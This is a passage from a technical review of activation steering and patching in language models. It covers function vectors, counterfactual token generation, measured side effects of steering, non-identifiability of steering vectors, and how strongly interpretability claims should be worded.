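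An earlier experiment by Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, supports this explanation. They ran models on examples of a task followed by a dummy word. They then took the last token's activation at a middle layer, which they had chosen using separate data, and patched it into a prompt that contained only a new word. Across 18 tasks, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without the patch, the models reached 10% to 20%.

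Hendel and colleagues also patched an activation for one task into prompts with examples of another. In the three pairs of tasks they tried, the model performed the patched task with 77% to 95% accuracy, so competing examples in the prompt don't necessarily prevent the patch from working.

The effect of a patch depends on its position as well as its layer. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, patching at the start of the reasoning produced the other prompt's answer 90.1% of the time, but patching at the fifth internal vector did so 0.5% of the time. A failed patch may therefore mean only that the researcher patched too early, too late or at the wrong token.

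### Other explanations for the effect of a large vector

A very long vector might change the answer regardless of its direction, so Shih and colleagues compared the function vector with vectors of the same length in other directions, shown in the last four rows of the table. In Llama, only the intended function vector clearly helped, but in Qwen, even the vector for a different task worked about as well.

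The scoring method may explain part of the result in Qwen. The alternative answer came from the same set as the right one, so for a past-tense task both were past-tense verbs. Anything that tied the answer more closely to the word in the question could raise the score, even if it gave the model no information about which task to perform.

Shih and colleagues also added the function vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a separate, lasting state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases they tested, across two models and four tasks, early subtraction removed the task-specific part of the effect. Much of the effect survived only when they delayed the subtraction until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 in Llama.

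This is evidence against a quick conversion into another form, but not against the vector's use as a state. The vector could have stayed in the residual stream until a later layer read it, and removing it before then would cancel its effect. The vectors came from heads in the middle of the network, so the layers that normally read those heads' outputs come later still.

In a relabelling test, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels. A vector that made the model choose the correct answer would raise label 0's lead over label 1 when label 0 was correct and lower it otherwise. In Qwen, steering reduced that lead by 1.41 on average when label 0 was correct and by 0.78 when it was not. In Llama, it reduced the lead by 0.03 when label 0 was correct and raised it by 0.48 when it was not. These results rule out a general "correct answer" signal, but a vector could represent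 word translation well without helping the model choose between two labels.

The steering results cover only one task and one layer per model, and the task differed between models, so they don't show that Llama generally responds more selectively than Qwen. The patches replaced only the last token's activation, but a task state could be spread over several tokens or layers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also patches other tokens, such as the line break before an answer, and searches for the best layer for each one.

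Much shorter vectors may work elsewhere. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on 12 tasks with difference-in-means vectors. He computed these from prompts with and without examples, then multiplied them by 0.5 to 5. Many worked well, with accuracies of 82% to 98% for the past tense. But these are the best results across all layers and strengths, so they don't show how well a vector works without scaling.

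### An edit of natural size that changes an inferred quantity

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, describe an edit that passes a test much like the one for the hidden bit. They gave models prompts in which a conference ran from January 13 to March 13, the same length of time as from May 13 to a date left blank. To answer "July", the model has to infer a two-month offset and add it to May.

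The prompt never states the offset. Arora and colleagues averaged the last token's activation over all combinations of months with the same offset, and then edited single runs:

h′ = h + (mean for the new offset − mean for the current offset)

Like the register edit, this moves the offset to a chosen value in each run. The vector is a difference between two means, so it has the size of an average natural change.

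Suppose the edit changes the offset from 2 to 6. The table shows what should happen if the model uses the new offset.

| Month in the second part | Answer with an offset of 2 | Answer with an offset of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| May | July | November |
| August | October | February |
| December | February | June |

The same vector has to produce a different answer in every row, which a push towards one particular month could not do. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit moved the model's preferences towards the shifted answer, most strongly at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 on, it became less effective, and an edit that used mean activations for each final answer instead of each offset worked better.

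That later edit can also turn July into November, but it is much closer to a push on the output, because its vector already specifies the new answer. Both edits produce the same final month, so checking only that month would not show that the earlier edit leaves the model to do the addition.

Arora and colleagues also showed that the later stage depends on the earlier one. At layer 15, they removed the part of the activation that depends jointly on the first two months and represents the offset. The representation of the answer that normally appears at layer 18 then largely failed to form.

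The steering pattern was similar across seven models and for weekdays, musical notes and months. Offset vectors from prompts about hours also shifted answers about months. But this evidence is less direct than the evidence for the hidden bit, because Arora and colleagues scored whether the shifted answer ranked in the top three, not whether it ranked first. The unedited Llama model ranked the right month first in 62% of cases and in the top three in 85%.

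*Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports a strong effect that is harder to interpret. Patching in the internal representation of another number made a model generate that number in 80% of cases, while random changes of natural size produced the intended number in only 9%. The comparison shows that the inserted value matters. But because the intended output is that same value, we would again expect this result whether the edit changed a state that later computation uses or pushed the model directly toward the answer.

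### A procedure for variables with a known update rule

The same design works for any variable whose next value the researcher can calculate, such as a running total, a position on a board or a variable in a computer program.

1. Write down what should follow from the original value and from the edited value, for each possible next operation. Use only cases where the two differ.
2. Check that the unedited model applies the rule correctly. If it often gets the next step wrong, a failed edit reveals very little.
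3. Estimate the edit from one set of examples, choose the layer and token on a second set, and report results on a third.
4. Change the value internally and leave the text alone. The edit has to come before the operation takes effect, and the measured output should be the result of the operation, not the edited value itself.
5. Repeat the test with random directions, and with directions outside the chosen subspace. These edits should have the same number of dimensions and, ideally, the same length.
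6. Keep the edited value and change the operation. The output should change according to the rule.
7. Take the edited value from another run whose next answer would be wrong here. The model should follow the current operation.
8. Block the connection that seems to carry the value, and then restore it. Include a similar connection that should not matter.

The first seven steps test whether the model uses the value. The last step tests how the value reaches later computation, and an inconclusive result there does not invalidate passing results on the first seven. If the value travels through many connections, as in D8, there may be no single connection that accounts for most of the effect.

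### When the update rule is unknown

No formula gives the next value of "refusal" or "the user is a child", but a researcher can still predict several effects of the proposed variable and test them with the same edit. For example, a model that represents its user as a child should explain a mortgage in simpler words, suggest different films and respond differently to a question about alcohol. If the edit only makes the model write short sentences, it probably won't change which films the model suggests. This test is weaker than the one for the hidden bit, because none of these questions has a single correct answer and a broad change of style could affect several of the answers at once.

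Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) developed a more systematic version of this test in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They saved a model's state after the first part of a prompt and only then chose what to ask next, for example to compare two items, reverse a relation or update a value. They treated two states as equivalent if they led to similar output probabilities across the whole set of questions. States that give the same answer to one question can still differ on others.

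They then transplanted a compact code for the state from one run to another. A good transplant changes the intended relation or value, leaves the others unchanged, and does not copy unrelated names from the other run. Blocking the routes that seemed to carry the code removed 75% of the effect, while blocking similar routes elsewhere removed 15%.

Ma and colleagues checked the method on 16 small networks whose internal organisation they knew. It classified 14 correctly, but reported a shared state in one of the 12 networks that had none. The method does not require naming the variable in advance, but its conclusions apply only to the kinds of questions in the set.

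Another option is to disable the later components that should use the edited value. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this with function vectors for simple patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. With no examples in the prompt, adding the vector at 25 times its original length raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 1% to 86%, whereas random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. Disabling nine later attention heads that retrieve the answer then reduced accuracy to 13%.

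The steered model clearly depended on those heads, but they might be necessary for any correct answer, however the model learned the pattern. The result therefore does not establish that they use the vector as a rule. A better test would be to supply vectors for two different patterns on the same prompts and check whether the heads retrieve a different item each time.

Researchers can also look for the new answer in the layers between the edit and the output, for example with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier activation. Failing to find the answer there is weak evidence that later computation doesn't use the edited value, because the model can respond to an edit through computations that such a readout does not detect. In one of Nadaf's experiments, a vector added at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model name the right capital city in 88% of cases.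 However, the right capital was among the lens's top ten tokens in at most 8% of cases at any layer, compared with at most 6% without steering.

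## Measuring what else the edit changes in the text

An edit can change a variable that the model uses and still change other things in the text. A vector meant to make a model's characters less stereotyped might also shorten the sentences or move the story to another city. Comparing one text generated with the edit to one generated without it is not enough to detect these side effects. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the two texts would probably differ even if the edit did nothing.

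Suppose a model continues the text "After college, Maria became a" with one of three possible words, and an edit changes the logits of those words. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2.0 | 51% | 1.0 | 19% |
| teacher | 1.5 | 31% | 1.5 | 31% |
| doctor | 1.0 | 19% | 2.0 | 51% |

Two samples from the unedited model differ at this word 61% of the time. A sample from the unedited model and one from the edited model differ not much more often, 72% of the time, even though the edit reversed the ranking of the words by probability. Over a whole paragraph, almost any two samples will differ somewhere.

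### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions into three levels, each of which requires more knowledge than the one before. For apologies in a chat model's replies, they could be:

- **Association:** Do replies contain more apologies when a certain component is high? Recorded runs are enough to answer this.
- **Intervention:** How does the share of replies with an apology change when a researcher adds a vector? This takes many samples with the vector and many without it.
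- **Counterfactual:** One particular reply contains no apology. Would it have contained one if the researcher had added the vector?

Suppose the vector raises the share of replies with an apology from 10% to 30%. It could be that 20% of replies gained an apology and none lost one, or that 30% gained one and the 10% that already had one lost it. Both possibilities fit the two percentages, so we can't answer the counterfactual question from the interventional result.

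Researchers often don't need the counterfactual, because they can answer a question such as whether steering makes replies longer by comparing average lengths over many samples. The counterfactual is more useful for finding out which parts of a text an edit affects, because researchers can compare two versions of the same sentence. If the model always picks the most likely word, running the prompt again with the edit gives the counterfactual. If it samples, researchers also have to keep the randomness the same in both runs.

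### Rerunning a sentence with the same noise

Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the choice of the next token as a fixed rule applied to the logits and some random noise:

next token = the token with the largest (logit + noise)

At every position, every token gets its own noise value drawn from a Gumbel distribution. A computer can generate each value as −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The rule reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. It also turns text generation into a structural causal model, in which the noise plays the role of the U terms in the equations for income and health.

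To find out how an observed sentence would have read with an edit, a researcher can infer the noise and use it again:

1. Run the unedited model on the observed sentence and record the logits at every position.
2. At each position, draw noise that makes the observed token win. Its total, M, is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, plus fresh Gumbel noise. For every other token, add fresh Gumbel noise to its logit to get a total T, then replace T with −log(e⁻ᵀ + e⁻ᴹ), which is always below M. Subtracting each logit from its total leaves the noise.
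3. Run the edited model on the same prompt. At each position, pick the token with the largest sum of edited logit and saved noise.
4. Repeat with new draws, because many different noise values fit the same sentence.

An edit that does nothing now reproduces the sentence word for word.

Suppose the unedited model wrote "nurse". The noise values in this table are invented, but they are consistent with that word.

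| Word | Noise | Total before the edit | Total after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.4 | **2.4** | 1.4 |
| teacher | 0.6 | 2.1 | **2.1** |
| doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

With this noise, the edited model writes "teacher", although "doctor" is now the most likely word and the logit of "teacher" has not changed. Noise of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.9 would also have produced "nurse" before the edit, but gives "doctor" after it. With noise of 1.5, 0.2 and −0.3, the word stays "nurse". A researcher should therefore report how often each version occurs instead of presenting one rewritten sentence as the answer.

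For longer texts, simple measures of change include the length of the opening the two versions share and the proportion of words that differ. Both count changes that the edit caused only indirectly. Suppose the original continues "and moved to Leeds", while in the edited version Maria became a doctor and moved to Chicago. The edit may have raised the logit of "Chicago" directly, or the word "doctor" may have raised it. To check, the researcher can feed the edited model the original words up to "moved to" and apply the same noise. If the model now produces "Leeds", the edit changed the city only by changing the profession.

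Long texts are harder to compare because each noise value is tied to a position in the text. If the edited model inserts one extra word, it generates every later word with noise that the researcher inferred for a different position, and the rest of the text may diverge for that reason alone. As a control, the researcher can force the same extra word into the unedited model's text, let that model continue with the saved noise, and see how much changes.

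### Why the answer depends on the noise model

Gumbel noise is one way to sample words from a model's probabilities. Another is to divide a line of length 1 into one segment per word, each as long as the word's probability, and pick a random point on the line. To work out the counterfactual, the researcher keeps the point and changes the segment lengths to match the edited model's probabilities. The table shows what the edited model would have written in the cases where the original word was "nurse" (percentages are rounded).

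| Method | nurse | teacher | doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the edited model | 19% | 31% | 51% |
| Same Gumbel noise | 37% | 15% | 49% |
| Same point, words in the order nurse, teacher, doctor | 37% | 61% | 3% |
| Same point, words in the order nurse, doctor, teacher | 37% | 0% | 63% |

All four methods produce word frequencies that match one another both before and after the edit, so no number of samples from the two models could show which row is right. The order of the words on the line determines whether the result is "teacher" or "doctor", although it has no effect on the model's ordinary output. A researcher who generated the original text with known software could save the random numbers and rerun the same sampler, but the result would then depend on how someone happened to program it.

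Chatzi and colleagues defend the Gumbel model by pointing to its counterfactual stability, which means that an observed word stays the same if it becomes more likely relative to every alternative. In their example, a model picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and A comes up. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, A would still have come up, whereas a fresh sample would give B 30% of the time.

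That requirement seems sensible, but it also favours the original text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of counterfactual always makes the observed token more likely. In the example with Maria, the chance of "nurse" is 37% with the saved noise and 19% in a fresh sample. A count of changed words can therefore make an edit look less disruptive than comparisons between fresh samples would, and any report of the count should name the noise model.

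Averages, such as how much longer or less fluent the edited texts are on average, don't have this problem. With enough samples, any of these noise models gives the same average. Sharing the noise between the two runs still often reduces the number of samples needed.

### Steering compared with changes to the prompt or weights

The Gumbel method uses only logits, so it works for any edit that doesn't change the vocabulary. That includes knowledge editing, which rewrites some weights to make the model state a different fact, and instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests. Both replace the functions in the affected layers with new ones that still depend on the prompt, so they are soft interventions on what those layers compute.

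*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of the side effects of setting a component, shifting it and changing the weights. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. The task was to make the model's answers to ordinary requests include a given concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The table shows average changes in Gemma-2-2B for six of the methods. For methods with adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues used the strength with the best combined score.

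| Method | What it changes | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | The prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | Weights, in four layers | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | Activations in every layer, by an amount that depends on the activation | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| S-PSR | The same, in one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| SSV | Activations in one layer, by adding a trained vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
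| DiffMean | Activations in one layer, by adding a difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The two plain shifts, SSV and DiffMean, do badly here. But the number of layers edited may matter more than whether the edit is a shift, because A-PSR and S-PSR are versions of one method, and the version that edits every layer has both a larger effect and smaller losses. Also, none of the six methods fixes a component at a constant value. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, since the task is to mention a concept that may be unrelated to the request.

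Yang and colleagues then averaged eleven side effects, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and the two in the table. No activation steering method beat Prompt Steering on the concept without a larger average side effect. A-PSR's average side effect was 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one, meaning that the eleven scores fell by an average of 11 or 12 percent of their range. The comparison with Prompt Steering hardly depended on weighting all eleven equally. It held for more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights, and for about 90% of sets that put most of the weight on a few measures.

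Side effects can also be worse on inputs unlike those the researcher used to choose the strength. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, DiffMean's gain in the concept stayed at 0.31, but its loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 and its loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. A researcher who measured only the gain in the concept would have concluded that the vector worked as well in those languages as in English.

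*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares setting and shifting more directly by steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion. One method, SwFC, adds a fixed amount. Another, StTP, moves a token's component to a target value, but only if the component is on the wrong side of a boundary. SwFC damaged general ability the most, and scores collapsed at high strengths. StTP did little harm when steering for compassion, but steering for honesty lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by 16 points. This happened because neutral text already lay on the "dishonest" side of the boundary, so the method edited it too. Setting a component only where it seems to need correction can therefore limit the damage, but a researcher should first check which side of the boundary neutral text falls on.

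### Side effects as the strength rises

Testing an edit at a single strength can't show how quickly its side effects grow. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured thousands of dose-response curves, which plot an outcome against the strength of the edit. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each, such as concision or thoroughness, by adding a difference-in-means vector. They applied each vector at five evenly spaced strengths, within a range where the text did not break down. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours.

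For every steered behaviour and every measured one, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores on each prompt and averaged the slopes:

slope = Σ(α − mean α) × score ÷ Σ(α − mean α)²

Suppose the strengths are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one behaviour scores 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The slope is 0.7 ÷ 10 = 0.07, so the total change over the range is 4 × 0.07 = 0.28.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a reliable slope, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median change for these pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, or about 0.05 to 0.06 per step. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, and steering for the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

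In all three models, about 64% of the variation in these side effects came from replies becoming more elaborate or more terse, which made many behaviours change together. Differences in reply length explained at most 19% of the effects, so checking the word count alone would not be enough.

Researchers sometimes compare the directions of two steering vectors to predict whether one will affect the behaviour the other targets. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. No symmetric measure could explain all of it, because two vectors often have opposite effects on each other's target behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by using unsteered text alone to estimate how a vector would change later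 layers. This method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged.

The straight lines are a reasonable summary, since the researchers found only slight curvature. But they chose the range of strengths to avoid incoherent text, so the results describe side effects only in text that still reads well. For stronger edits, incoherence is also an outcome to measure. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports the rate of the intended behaviour at each dose over 100 prompts, with its standard error, alongside the shares of degenerate and off-topic replies. Readers can then see whether a high success rate comes from a dose at which many replies are nonsense.

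The dose also needs a unit. For the same nominal dose, *Genesis Steering* multiplies the length of the added vector by 1.36 in Tülu-3-8B and by 1.14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to allow for the typical size of activations at the edited layer. Reporting only a coefficient makes it hard for others to repeat the edit or compare it with one in another model.

### Exam scores and written text

Results on how steering affects general ability seem to conflict. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, usually changed by less than 5% across six models and several steering strengths. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while two ways of prompting the model for the same traits scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence.

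The models, vectors and strengths differ, and so does the kind of test. Yang and colleagues scored MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from the logits of the answer options, so the model didn't have to write anything. A small disturbance may still leave the right option with the highest logit, but in a written reply, small disturbances can accumulate from one token to the next. A stable exam score is therefore weak evidence that steered text will be coherent.

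A score can also fall when the model's answers are still correct. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, and tests it at every 10 degrees of the circle. Scores mostly held steady, except in Qwen2.5-3B, where they dropped between 160° and 280°. Accuracy on the mathematics questions fluctuated, partly because models often wrote the right answer in a format that the scoring program didn't accept. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would reveal this.

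Steering can also improve some scores. Yang and colleagues found that certain weak vectors raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, and that the gain disappeared or became a loss when they reversed the vector. The improvement therefore depended on the vector's direction and was not a general benefit of a small disturbance. It is still a side effect, and testing negative as well as positive strengths is an easy way to check whether it comes from the concept being steered.

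## Wording the claim

An experiment can support some claims but provide far too little evidence for others. Runs with and without a vector are enough to support the claim "Adding this vector changed the output on these prompts." To claim "The model represents honesty here and uses it," a researcher also needs evidence from unedited runs and from later computation. The table shows what evidence each claim requires, for a component that a researcher believes stands for honesty.

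| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Adding this vector at this layer and strength changed the output on these prompts. | Runs with and without the vector on the same prompts |
| The effect depends on this direction. | Much smaller effects from random and unrelated directions of the same length |
| The vector works on similar prompts. | The same effect on prompts that played no part in choosing the vector, layer or strength |
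| The activation carries information about honesty. | Unedited runs in which the component varies with honesty, even when formality and topic stay the same |
| The output normally depends on this component. | Edits that give the component values the model itself produces, with checks for hidden pathways |
| Later computation uses the component as honesty. | Several predicted consequences that change with the question, as in the test on the hidden bit |
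| The model represents honesty here and uses it. | Evidence of information, dependence and use together |
| This is the model's honesty mechanism. | All of that, plus evidence that no other part of the network does the same job |

If a steering vector is far longer than any natural change, the result can support the sentences in the table down to the one about similar prompts. It is weak evidence for the rest, because the unedited model never makes such a large change. The sentences are also partly independent, since an activation may carry information about honesty that no later layer uses, and an output may depend on a component that represents something other than honesty.

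### Naming the quantity, the edits and the alternatives

Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone making a claim about a model's internals should state three things:

- **The estimand:** the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly.
- **The intervention class:** the kinds of edit that the claim is about.
- **The equivalence class:** the hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.

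Their illustration of an equivalence class is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. Similarly, an experiment on a network can distinguish two hypotheses only if it includes an edit or a prompt for which they predict different results.

One case study by Joshi and colleagues is a steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite or more likely to refuse. The experiment measures how the output changes with the strength α. A paper that reports "the model has a refusal variable" is making a different claim, that the vector corresponds to a variable the model normally uses to decide whether to refuse. They list explanations that the experiment does not rule out. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, or the vector may exploit a shortcut that the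 model does not normally take.

To narrow these down, they suggest testing whether the vector still works on other kinds of text, whether its effect is specific to a small subspace, and whether edits along it combine with the rest of the computation as a high-level model predicts. Until those tests are done, they would call the vector a handle for controlling the behaviour.

For example, a report might read, with invented numbers: "Adding v at layer 14 raised the share of polite replies from 30% to 70% on 500 customer emails. Adding random vectors of the same length raised it to 33%. We did not test whether v also makes replies more formal." The last sentence shows readers which alternative to test next.

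Naming a concept requires the same care. If the honest examples in a data set are also more formal, evidence that a component represents honesty is equally good evidence that it represents formality. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the label as a property of the component and the data set together. A second data set in which honesty and formality vary separately would show which label fits better.

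### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. They classified each of 186 claims twice on Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual, once by what the method can establish and once by what the wording asserts. They counted probing as association, and patching, ablation and steering as intervention. They classified wording such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual, the top level.

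The wording of 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. In 41.1% of the claims, it was one level too strong, typically where a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". In another 12.4%, it was two levels too strong, as when a paper said that a model "encodes" something on the basis of a successful probe.

These percentages are rough. Language models did the annotation, with some human oversight. When seven models repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5, which had produced the original 53.5%, gave 42% this time. All seven agreed on the level of a claim's wording in only 34% of cases.

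The coding rules were also strict. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim that no other circuit exists, even if the paper said elsewhere that others might exist. Treating such phrases as conventions lowers the figure to 47%. The rules also aren't fully consistent with the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors. The annotators' codebook puts "encodes" on the top level, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, so someone who followed the checklist could fail the audit.

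Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. Several groups had replicated one of the papers with overstated wording. The audit does show that readers can't infer what an experiment tested from verbs like "encodes".

Pearl's hierarchy is an awkward scale for this purpose because its top level, counterfactuals, is sometimes easy to reach in a network. Rerunning a prompt with the edit and with sampling turned off shows what the network would have done on that prompt, but it doesn't show that the edited component represents honesty, or that editing another component would not have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recognise this as a separate problem, which they call an identification gap.

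### Why many vectors can produce the same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. For a small shift, the effect on the logits is approximately linear:

new logits ≈ old logits + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. If a vector v₀ lies in the null-space of J, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ steers exactly as well as v. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors steer as well as v.

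Three of the assumptions are mild: the network's functions are smooth almost everywhere, the prompts are varied, and steering has some effect. The linear approximation is more restrictive, because it can fail at high strengths. The argument also requires a nonzero vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. A model has many more logits than numbers in an activation, so the shape of J does not guarantee that one exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that many directions have very little effect, but this makes vectors only nearly equivalent. J also differs between prompts, and v₀ must have no effect on any of them, so fewer such vectors remain as the prompts become more varied.

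Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions from activations on 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these activations varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But a direction along which activations hardly vary can still affect the output, as the dormant directions in the dispute over subspace patching showed. And if each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts could have revealed variation in at most 199 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same as the ineffective ones.

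They also tested the prediction directly on Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

The logits changed far more than the trait scores. The table shows how far they moved in Qwen.

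| Trait | Effect of adding the steering vector | Further effect of a perpendicular vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 |

The perpendicular vector moved the logits about as far as steering itself did, so the outputs were not equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. In Qwen, the perpendicular vector had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of this replacement, which is roughly what geometry alone predicts. Adding the perpendicular vector changes the activation by the length of v. Replacing v with a random vector changes it by about √2 times that length, because v and the random vector are almost perpendicular. The predicted ratio is therefore about 1/√2, or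 0.71. In Llama the ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so perpendicular vectors were somewhat less disruptive there than geometry predicts.

The experiments therefore support the more modest claim that vectors that affect the logits differently can produce similar scores for a trait. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors are better evidence for this claim, since they pointed in different directions but worked through largely the same connections. Researchers can safely write "a vector for politeness", but they need more evidence to write "the politeness vector".

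A claim about a variable can be justified even when more than one vector fits the results. Suppose later layers read only the first number in an activation. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 5), and behaviour alone can't show which vector is right. But both raise the first number by 1, so the experiment does identify that change, and the claim can be about the first number instead of either vector.

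### Matching a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction requires more than a change in behaviour. The researcher has to find a mapping from an algorithm's variables to parts of the network such that interchange interventions produce the same outputs in the algorithm and the network.

Swapping variables between inputs is a much harder test than steering. A steering experiment often tests a single prediction, that adding more of the vector produces more of the behaviour. An algorithm with two variables of ten values each has 100 possible inputs. Any input can be the base, any can be the source, and the researcher can swap either variable, which gives 20,000 predictions to test. Most of these predictions would be wrong if the swap only pushed the model towards one answer.

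The standard depends on which mappings the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. With such a mapping, a perfect match would provide no information about how the network works.

Two different algorithms can fit the same network. Suppose a network's activation is a single number from 1 to 4, and the network outputs "yes" for 1 and 4 and "no" for 2 and 3. The comparison algorithm outputs "yes" if its two bits are equal and otherwise "no". The lookup algorithm stores the answer as one variable and has a spare bit that it ignores.

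| Activation | Network's answer | Comparison: first bit, second bit | Lookup: answer, spare bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0, 0 | yes, 0 |
| 2 | no | 0, 1 | no, 0 |
| 3 | no | 1, 0 | no, 1 |
| 4 | yes | 1, 1 | yes, 1 |

With activation 1 as the base and activation 3 as the source, copying the first bit gives 1, 0, which is activation 3, and the network answers "no", as the comparison algorithm does. Copying the stored answer instead gives "no" with a spare bit of 0, which is activation 2, and the network's output again matches the algorithm's. The outputs also match for every other swap, so both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

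Restricting the mapping can decide between the two algorithms. Under the comparison algorithm, the activation is 1 + 2 × first bit + second bit, which is linear. No linear formula works for the lookup algorithm, because changing the spare bit from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the activation when the answer is "yes" and 1 when it is "no". A researcher who allows only linear mappings will therefore choose the comparison algorithm, but that choice depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly.

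Sutter and colleagues note that most researchers make this assumption, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a mapping to get a better fit if researchers drop it.

One reply is that the proof concerns unrestricted mappings, so it doesn't make results with simple ones uninformative. Distributed alignment search, for example, only rotates the activation. Researchers can also test how much the mapping itself contributes to the match by fitting the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights or to a rival algorithm, then measuring accuracy on held-out inputs. If accuracy is as high with these controls, the match is not evidence for the proposed algorithm.

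A linear mapping is no guarantee either. For instance, the pathways that Liu and Chen planted often accounted for the successes of distributed alignment search. A claim based on causal abstraction should therefore state the mapping, the controls and the accuracy, for example: "A linear mapping to 16 dimensions at layer 12 matched the algorithm in 92% of new cases, compared with 11% for a network with random weights."

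### When control is enough

Much of this matters less to someone who only wants to control a model. A company whose chatbot refuses too many harmless questions can collect a sample of real questions, add a vector to the model's activations, and count how many refusals disappear and how many harmful requests the model now answers. If the vector does better than a new prompt or more training, the company doesn't need to know whether the model has a refusal variable.

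According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues defended this pragmatic view in 2025. They recommended choosing proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards the ultimate goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. Improving an internal measure, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, would not count as progress.

There are good reasons for this. Automatic scores for how well a description fits a feature can be high even when the structure is random, whereas a drop in unnecessary refusals is useful in itself. Many vectors produce the same behaviour, but this doesn't matter for control because any of them will do. Joshi and colleagues accept that steering may require less precise knowledge than editing a fact. A subspace that contains several related concepts may be enough for steering.

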